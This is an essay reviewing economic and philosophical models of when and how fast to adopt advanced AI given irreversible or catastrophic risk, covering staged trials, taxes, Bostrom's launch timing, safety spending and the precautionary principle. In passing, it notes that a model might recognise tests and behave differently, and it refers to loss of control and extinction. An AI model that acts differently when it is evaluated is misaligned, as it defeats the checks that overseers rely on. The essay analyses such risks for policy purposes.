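Gans thinks laboratory testing works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test. Regulators already rely on such testing for medicines and building materials, and he would extend it to AI used in the same fields. It also suits some dangerous abilities of AI models. Before giving anyone else access to a model, developers can test whether it helps novices with biological weapons. Testing is less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use, but researchers could design better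 tests, so widespread adoption isn't the only remedy.

Tests reveal much less about harms that depend on how people respond to one another. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once it is deployed. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that misinformation and the replacement of workers are also hard to assess without real deployment. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be hard to test for too, because it comes from many firms and governments changing at once.

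Gans points out that generative AI in schools might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but might also give them new and more personal ways to learn, and laboratory experiments could not show which effect is larger. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversibility, because schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. If both accounts are right, people can discover the harm only by using the technology, and can do little about it once they have. In that case, Gans's model implies that adoption should be partial at most, unless the chance of harm is low.

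In both models, the damage falls only on the part of the economy that has adopted the technology, so slow adoption limits the loss. This would not be true of human extinction or a worldwide loss of control. Suppose instead that discovering the harm in Gans's example left everyone stuck with full adoption, however small the first step. The second period would then bring full adoption whether or not the planner found harm, with an expected yield of 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. Learning by use would be worth nothing, and any test that could detect harm beforehand would be better. Gans does not claim that his model covers such cases. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares to the harms that people expected from earlier information technology.

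In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an extremely capable system would probably carry risks that are hard to imagine precisely, and that the only proper way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". This approach assumes that risks will become apparent after release while they are still small enough to correct. That may be true of fraud or faulty advice, but it is least likely to hold for the largest risks.

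### What a trial can reveal

If people learn about a technology by using it, they might still learn most of what they need from a small group of users. In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself favours more small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

How much we can learn from a small trial depends on how quickly information accumulates. In Gans's model, it accumulates in proportion to use. If a tenth of the economy adopts AI and nobody notices any harm, the estimated chance of harm falls only from 25% to 23%. If half the economy adopts it and nobody notices any harm, the estimate falls from 25% to 14%.

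Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about small trials. They assume that the first users reveal the most, so the chance of getting useful information rises steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose that a trial on a share *x* of the economy produces useful information with probability *x*ᵃ, where *a* is below 1, so that only full adoption is certain to produce it. In Gans's irreversible example, the value of a trial becomes 0.675*x*ᵃ(1 − *x*), and the best trial covers a share *a*/(1 + *a*). This share is one half when *a* = 1, as Gans assumes, a third when *a* = 0.5, and 9% when *a* = 0.1. As *a* falls from 1 to 0.1, the value of the best trial rises from about 0.17 to 0.48. So if the first few users expose most problems, learning by use favours a small trial over fast adoption.

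Companies sometimes restrict a release to learn about a technology's risks. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found this implausible. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026 as a counterexample. Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, which they interpret as a way to gather information about the model's risks before a wider release.

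A trial of this kind can show how a model fails, how its users misuse it and whether safeguards hold up against people who try to break them, but not what happens when everyone has the model. If a tenth of firms replace their staff with AI, for example, those workers can look for jobs at the other nine-tenths, so wages may hardly move. A harm that begins only when most of the economy has adopted AI would not appear in any small trial, so a good result would not be evidence against it.

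Trials can also end too early. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm people see in the short run equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. Under this assumption, short trials are imprecise but correct on average. Dependence on AI would break the assumption, because it does little harm at first and more as people lose the skills they no longer use. Longer trials would help, but the people in them might become dependent as well.

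Governments and developers could also try to make adoption easier to reverse. In the 25% example, this would raise the value of learning by use from 0.17 to 0.675. Gans suggests public funding for several kinds of AI architecture, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where the industry became tied to early designs chosen by military criteria, although other designs might have been safer and more efficient. He also proposes investing early in ways to limit damage, such as cybersecurity, retraining and time-stamped archives that nobody can falsify later. Limiting the damage a harmful technology would do also weakens the case for rushing adoption in order to find out about it.

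### Why private firms adopt too fast

In practice, firms make most adoption decisions, rather than the planner assumed so far, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms will generally adopt too early. This happens even without a race between rivals, because each sector in their model has just one representative firm. The firm keeps all the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so it applies the same adoption condition with a smaller value of *d*.

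In one illustration, the damage a firm itself suffers is the square root of the damage to society. When the chance of disaster is 5%, society wants adoption only in sectors where social damage is below 1.35. Firms adopt wherever their own damage is below 1.35, which means in every sector where social damage is below about 1.82.

A tax can close this gap. If *f* is the damage that falls on the firm, the right yearly tax on using the new technology is

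τ = μλη(*d* − *f*)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ),

the expected loss that the firm ignores. Take a sector with social damage of 1.69, of which the firm bears 1.3. The firm expects to lose 0.094 a year from the risk of getting stuck and to gain 0.1, so it adopts. The expected loss to society is 0.143. A tax of 0.049, about 5% of the output from the new technology, makes the firm wait. The tax should eventually fall to zero if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves (λ > *g*ₙ). Otherwise growing damages outweigh growing confidence.

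This requires a different tax for each sector. A single rate delays everyone but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, because that order depends on how much damage each firm bears itself. Acemoglu and Lensman mention pervasive disinformation, which may be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. If the sectors most dangerous to society are the safest for their owners, they will adopt first at any uniform tax rate.

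Acemoglu and Lensman propose sector limits, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low social damage may use the technology freely, while the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some such limit always improves on leaving firms alone, provided that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. They also prove that combining limits with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. Regulators must know roughly which uses are dangerous, which Acemoglu and Lensman consider a reasonable assumption. They cite the European Union's proposal for its AI Act, which placed stricter rules on uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

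Taxes work well in their model partly because firms and regulators agree on the chance of disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues drop this assumption. Suppose a developer expects to earn 10 from a release that would cause 100 in damage if it went wrong. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 20%, but the developer puts it at 5%. Even if the developer had to pay for all the damage afterwards, it would expect to pay only 5 and would go ahead, although the regulator expects 20 in damage.

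The regulator could charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate. But an optimistic developer also expects more from a later release, so it would still run too large a trial in preparation. The tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should instead either permit a release or require a trial of limited size, and then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs to do this. However, this approach treats the regulator's own beliefs as the right standard, so a regulator that is too fearful or too relaxed would still make the wrong decision.

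Other economists have also moved from fixed rules towards limits that change with the evidence. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Koh and Sanguanmoo found in 2025 that a regulator who doesn't know how firms learn should cap the use of a technology and adjust the cap over time.

For irreversible technologies, the approval scheme depends on whether a trial can be contained. Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their main model that the developer can fully withdraw the system after the first period. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period does not count, so a trial has no value and the regulator can only release the system to everyone or refuse. That conclusion is too pessimistic if only the trial's own users would be stuck with the system, since in Gans's example even an irreversible trial is worth running. But if the system could spread beyond those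 users, for instance if someone copied its weights, a small trial could commit everyone to it.

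## How large a gamble would be worth taking for people alive today?

In the models above, waiting reduces output, and an economy can make up some of that loss later. But if superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, people would also die while they waited for it, and that loss is irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the usual comparison, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

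Bostrom asks only what would be best for people already alive. This is a narrow form of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. He leaves aside the impersonal view, on which the loss of good future lives is bad even if no one is deprived of them. In his calculations, the only loss from extinction is the remaining years of people alive today.

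### Now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that, after a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

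This limit is so high because it assumes people could expect 1,400 years of life after a launch. If they could expect only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as present ones. The limit also depends on pure time preference, which means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra years are too far away to count for much.

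### When to stop waiting

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous, so the choice is usually about when to launch rather than whether to launch at all. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the yearly death rate afterwards, *P* the chance that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that chance.

Suppose we postpone the launch by a year, and measure the effects in units of one post-launch life, which is 1,400 years. The risk falls by *rP*. A person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the wait and so missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *P*. Those who survive the wait get an extra ordinary year of life, which is worth *m*₁, or one year in 1,400. Waiting is therefore right as long as

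*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The two sides are equal when the risk is

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

and that is when to launch. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, this is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is three or four months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine and a half years.

| Rate at which risk falls | Launch at a risk of | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
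|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 3% a year | 44% | none | 4 years | 20 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | 3–4 months | 9.5 years | 14 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast.

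These waits are probably too short, because a death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left, which assumes that everyone's chance of dying is the same every year. But most people die old, and much of the world's population is young. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the population a year. This current rate is what matters for a short delay, because the harm from waiting a year depends on how many people die in that year. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so we can assume 1%. The rule is then to launch once the risk has fallen to about 8%, which means waiting almost nine years from a starting risk of 20%, and about 18 years from 50%.

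The exact length of life after launch matters much less for timing, unless the gain is small. With Bostrom's death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, endless life would raise the risk at which people should launch only from 19% to 20%, and a lifespan of 200 years would lower it to 16%. If people could expect just 60 years after a launch, they should wait until the risk fell to about 7%, which would take 20 years from a starting risk of 50%.

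Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying in that time than they now face over ten years. He doubts that near-superintelligent systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most patients. That is a fair point about the next few years, but he gives no probability of a breakthrough during the decades his longer waits would take.

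### Impatience and risk aversion

Pure time preference makes the best launch date later if life after launch is longer but no better, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying now counts almost in full. If life after launch is much better, impatient people also want the improvement soon, which can make the best date earlier. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows both effects for a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life after launch is twice as good.

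People may also value a tenth extra century less than the first. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore adds risk aversion, using estimates from health economics of how people value longer lives. His example assumes a 3% discount rate and that life after launch is twice as good. With his middle estimate, the wait grows from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk starts at 50%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is about a year, whereas without risk aversion people would launch right away.

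These changes are modest, but they rest on an extrapolation from health studies, in which people think about gaining years or decades. Nobody has had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and one of 1,400 years.

The worst outcome in the model is a quick death, but some permanent harms would leave people alive. If a launch gave everyone 1,400 years under a tyranny that made life worse than death, living longer would make the loss greater. A 10% chance of such a life could cancel out a 10% chance of a good life of the same length.

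### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the actual system, because they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at 70% a year for a few weeks or months, at 25% a year for about another year, then at 5 or 10%, and eventually at 2%. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists, and it can even be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

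A short pause can still leave a large risk. If a system has a 40% chance of killing everyone when researchers first complete it, reducing that risk at a rate of 70% a year for three months and then 25% a year for another year brings it down to 22%. If progress then slows to 5% a year, the researchers should launch under the rule at any risk below 32%, so the pause should end after 15 months. With a death rate of 1% instead of 2.5%, they would have to wait until the risk was about 15%, which would take about seven more years.

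With safety tests, the launch date can depend on the results instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the system's risk when it first exists, and that the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%. The chance of failing each test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The average risk is 50% before any test. A single pass would lower it to about 20%, while a single failure would raise it to about 80%. Launching early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures is better for people on average than any fixed date. A pass is weaker evidence if the system can recognise tests, and Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

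Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful control apparatus, or a temporary ban could become permanent. These last two outcomes would also be hard to reverse. Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculates.

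A longer pause would need rivals to hold back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states that each weigh the possible harm from a catastrophe against what they expect to gain from racing. If the risk is high enough, given the gap between their capabilities, each state does best to pause, even though it cares only about itself. A state that believes the risk is lower than that would keep racing.

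### Old and young, sick and healthy

No single launch date is best for everyone. If the risk from launching is falling at 10% a year, someone whose yearly chance of dying is 10% should want a launch as soon as that risk reaches about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch. This person loses almost no life expectancy by waiting a year, so if only length of life matters, they should wait for as long as the risk keeps falling and they stay young. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than comfortable people do.

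Many people hold that benefits to the worse off should count for more, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to have less time left. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The old are worse off, and so have the stronger claim, if we count the years people have left, but the young are worse off if we count the years people have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second idea. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, since both would otherwise have lives of the same length.

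Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, an early launch risks a serious loss for the young and offers the old little gain, so the launch should come much later. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show whether they would let their grandchildren face a 20% risk of death so that they could live longer themselves.

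Bostrom replies that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out. He offers no measurements, and the two may not be equally strong. Many people would accept an earlier death to protect a child, but few parents would want their child to do the same for them.

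### More income or more life

If AI made people richer but not longer-lived, the acceptable risk would be far smaller for anyone strongly averse to risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where a planner weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. With logarithmic utility, so that doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to their welfare, the planner would accept up to about a one-in-three risk of extinction. With stronger risk aversion, the planner would accept only around 2% or less.

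A small example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose that each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person now consumes in it. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing everything then outweighs 10% more consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If relative risk aversion is 3 (it is 1 for logarithmic utility), extra consumption loses value much faster, so the planner should stop after less than two and a half years, when the total risk is about 2%.

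The acceptable risk rises again if AI also reduces mortality, a result that Jones (2025) calls surprising in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Rich people may have little use for more goods, but extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the years they risk losing. If AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan and people wanted as many expected years as possible, they would accept a risk of up to 50% even if they had no use for more money. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree more than one would expect from their numbers. A very large gamble is worth taking only if AI greatly prolongs life, and if people are risk-averse enough, no amount of wealth alone would justify it.

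### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people alive today should pay to make it safer, considering only their own interests. He was struck that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

Let *s* be the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ the risk of extinction, and η the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Let *V* be the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The best share then satisfies

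*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value for η and 1% a reasonable one for δ. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which he presents as a lower bound.

For his main estimate, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. He concludes that a country should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions in ten million simulations, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective.

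However, the March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix up its units. A cut in risk of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. Jones puts US income per head at $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years would cost that person about $134,000. The model seems to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income, which makes the spending look ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, the best level of spending in the main case is zero, and 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. The lower bound of 1.8% is correct as a share of one year's income, but it comes to only 0.18% a year if the spending lasts a decade.

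The general argument still holds for people who think the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the units corrected, those figures would justify spending about 8% or 16% of GDP a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. But this still assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk, and there is no evidence for estimating that fraction.

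Other dangers would reduce the amount, because people who survive AI might die of something else. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends this reasoning to the risk of extinction. In its model, people discount the future both because they will die and because humanity might go extinct, so acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens their incentive to prevent it.

Spending on safety would also change the best time to launch. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 3% a year, the best time to launch is after four years, when the risk is 44%. If better safety research makes the risk fall by 10% a year, the best time is after nine and a half years, when the risk is 19%. People who pay for such research should therefore often be willing to wait longer for its results.

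### One decision for everyone

Bostrom notes that *P* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose that a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch is an improvement by this measure, though most people would call it mass murder. The measure scores this plan the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, because it adds up years regardless of who gets them.

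Unequal access raises the same problem in a less extreme form. If only 5% of people got the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 108 years. A risk of up to 63% would then pass the test, although 95% of people would take that risk for no benefit.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress to continue is not, even if the totals were equal. The first reply is right, and his later models add risk aversion, though he discusses priority for the worse off without including it in any of them. The second is less convincing, because some people would have to decide to launch superintelligence,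 knowing that it might kill everyone else.

Unlike surgery, which a patient can refuse, a launch would affect everyone at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent and argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also thinks that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess without survey evidence, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people would accept the risk either. Bostrom could answer the objection about consent as he answered another critic, by saying that one can work out what a choice would do for people without settling who should make it.

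Häggström also objects that Bostrom's remark about leaving the impersonal view for later is a "deniability clause", which lets him disown conclusions that policymakers may act on. Bostrom states the paper's limits in its title, abstract and conclusion, and writes that the paper does not by itself support any policy. In the online discussion, he said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he sees it as one part of a more plausible view. But he also writes, without that qualification, that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. The analogy is appropriate only if the end of humanity takes away nothing except the remaining years of the people then alive.

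Even a view that counts only existing people can favor a smaller gamble, because many of them care whether humanity survives. Suppose each person alive today, including those who would die before the launch, cared about this as much as about living another 1,400 years. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, this would lengthen the best wait from nine and a half years to about 17 and a half, and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 9%. If they cared about it only as much as about living another 100 years, the best wait would grow by less than a year. Nobody has measured how much people care, and the answer would probably depend heavily on how they were asked.

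The impersonal view would change the timing far more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Individual deaths matter less because other people take their place, so the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance were 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again started at 50% and fell at a rate of 10% a year, the best time to launch would be in about 39 years, when the risk from AI had fallen to 1%.

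## Does permanence justify precaution when the probabilities are unknown?

Bostrom's launch dates depend on the chance that superintelligence kills everyone and on how quickly research reduces that chance, and nobody can defend a figure for either. The economist John Maynard Keynes saw no scientific basis for putting probabilities on many questions about the future, such as whether there would be a European war or what copper would cost in twenty years. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), whose title comes from Keynes, Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60%, and sees no grounds for any answer.

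Some economists deny that probabilities are ever unknown in this sense. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal it. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, but the dogs may still not know the real odds. Similarly, a company that releases an AI system acts as if the risk were below some level. We can infer from its decision how much risk it accepts, but not how dangerous the system is.

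People who don't know the probabilities sometimes treat every outcome as equally likely, but the probabilities they get then depend on how they list the outcomes. If the list has only "benign" and "hazardous", the chance of a hazard is one half. If it splits "hazardous" into misuse and loss of control, the chance rises to two-thirds, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Usually people know at least the range of possible outcomes, and that may be enough to make a decision. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake wherever the true figure lies. The choice is much harder when the range runs from a large benefit to a catastrophe.

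### Weak and strong forms of the principle

The precautionary principle is partly a response to cases in which regulators waited for proof and acted too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease. One of the most quoted versions is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out only one excuse for delay, and governments can still reject a measure for other reasons, such as its cost.

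The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Critics have taken this to mean that developers must prove beyond all doubt that a product is safe, which nobody could do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statement only requires developers to meet some standard of proof before going ahead, rather than requiring opponents to meet one to stop them.

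The burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a reason not to look for harm. AI developers usually know more about their systems than anyone else, so there is a good case for making them produce the evidence.

Regulators can also build caution into how they handle evidence. Toxicologists take a dose that animals tolerate and usually divide it by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people. They use this margin because they would rather restrict a safe substance unnecessarily than allow too much of a dangerous one. They don't claim that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals.

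The most demanding form of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein attacks, would require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Critics say this form is impossible to follow, because regulation also creates risks, and that the weak form is trivial, because nobody demands complete certainty before taking precautions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that even the weak form restricts how officials may decide. He argues that they should avoid any method that scientific uncertainty can stall, such as a cost-benefit analysis that can't be completed without probabilities.

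*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is one of several recent attempts to extend the precautionary principle to AI. It applies the principle to existential threats and argues that states have an international obligation to regulate the technology. One precedent it cites is California's SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent catastrophes from models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist". Opponents said the bill would discourage innovation and make AI business in California too risky, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

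*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that regulators cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. It concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and it favours rules for particular uses of AI. This position is reasonable for harms that people can survive and correct, but a permanent loss might leave nobody able to apply what was learned.

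### Comparing the rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making decisions without probabilities. Suppose a government can let a technology spread quickly, allow it in stages, or stop it. Allowing it in stages brings slightly smaller benefits than letting it spread quickly, but lets the government catch a hazard before the damage becomes permanent.

| | Benign | Hazardous | Worst result | Greatest regret | Expected value at 1% hazard | At 20% | At 60% |
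|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | −120 | −560 |
| Proceed in stages | 80 | −60 | −60 | 60 | 78.6 | 52 | −4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst result, which here means stopping. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Stopping a benign technology loses 100 compared with going fast, while releasing a hazardous one in stages loses 60 compared with stopping. A government following the minimax regret rule should therefore proceed in stages.

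If *p* is the probability of a hazard, the expected values are 100 − 1,100*p* for going fast, 80 − 140*p* for going in stages and 0 for stopping. Going fast is best when *p* is below about 2%, going in stages is best from there to about 57%, and stopping is best above that. People can therefore disagree widely about the danger and still agree on going in stages. AI researchers and Hinton have given figures of 5 to 20% for the worst outcomes, which fall inside this range, though the range depends on the payoffs.

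Supporters of precaution disagree about which decision rule expresses it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a dose of iron acetate might save. The treatment would certainly harm animals that drink the water, and the lake might die anyway. A decision-maker who follows minimax regret treats the lake, because failing to save it when treatment would have worked is a worse mistake than harming the animals for nothing. One who follows maximin does nothing, because the worst outcome is to poison the animals and still lose the lake. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to forgone benefits.

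However, minimax regret has the odd feature that removing an option the government would not have chosen can change its decision. If the staged loss in the table were 90 instead of 60, the rule would still favour stages, with a greatest regret of 90 against 100 for stopping. But if going fast became impossible, the greatest regret from stopping would fall to 80, and the rule would favour stopping.

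Maximin can be absurdly cautious, since following it would mean stopping even if the worst staged loss were 1 and the possible gain were a million. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to special cases, such as a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. It would be foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50.

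Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would otherwise risk an unacceptable outcome. That outcome must also be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster likewise holds that a catastrophe must be minimally plausible before it justifies precautions, because people can imagine any number of disasters. The evidence on precursors to loss of control helps show that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough, although we cannot tell from it how likely the full catastrophe is.

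The claim that people care little about the gains from AI is harder to defend. Sunstein says eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A healthy person in a rich country might accept that loss, but someone who will die without a new treatment would not. Some defenders of Gardiner's approach reply that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This argument doesn't require people to care little about the gains, but it gives the worst outcome nearly infinite weight.

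The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues for precaution on grounds of justice. Her climate example compares two outcomes, one in which the world spends money on precautions that prove unnecessary and one in which it suffers a methane release that makes survival very difficult. She thinks we must take the precautions even though we don't know the odds, because the people worst off after the methane release would be so much worse off than anyone who had lost money. The argument is weaker if precautions also cause deaths, as a long delay to medical AI might.

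Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision. If a precaution costs almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends it, so the conditions give little guidance about expensive precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that one rule underlies all precautionary practice. Its examples come from navigation, where people use several methods that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

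Sunstein also points out that a society might face 10 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. If it spent all it could on eliminating even one of them, it might have nothing left for serious dangers that were 90% likely to occur. He proposes narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of a harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case.

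In the 2024 essay, Sunstein says those precautions make most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and the precautions do not cause very large losses. He admits that no rule settles the hardest cases, but he thinks strong protection against a catastrophe of unknown probability is reasonable if it would be imprudent to wait and learn. AI is one of his examples. Staged release fits his conditions better than a ban because it gives up only 20 of the 100 units of benefit in the table.

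People can give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this risk-avoidance and argues that it supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. In a simple version, we square the probability of the good outcome and give the remaining weight to the bad one, so a 90% chance that the technology is benign counts as 81%. In the table, going fast would then be best only below a hazard probability of about 1%, and stopping would be best above about 35% instead of 57%.

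### How large is a permanent loss?

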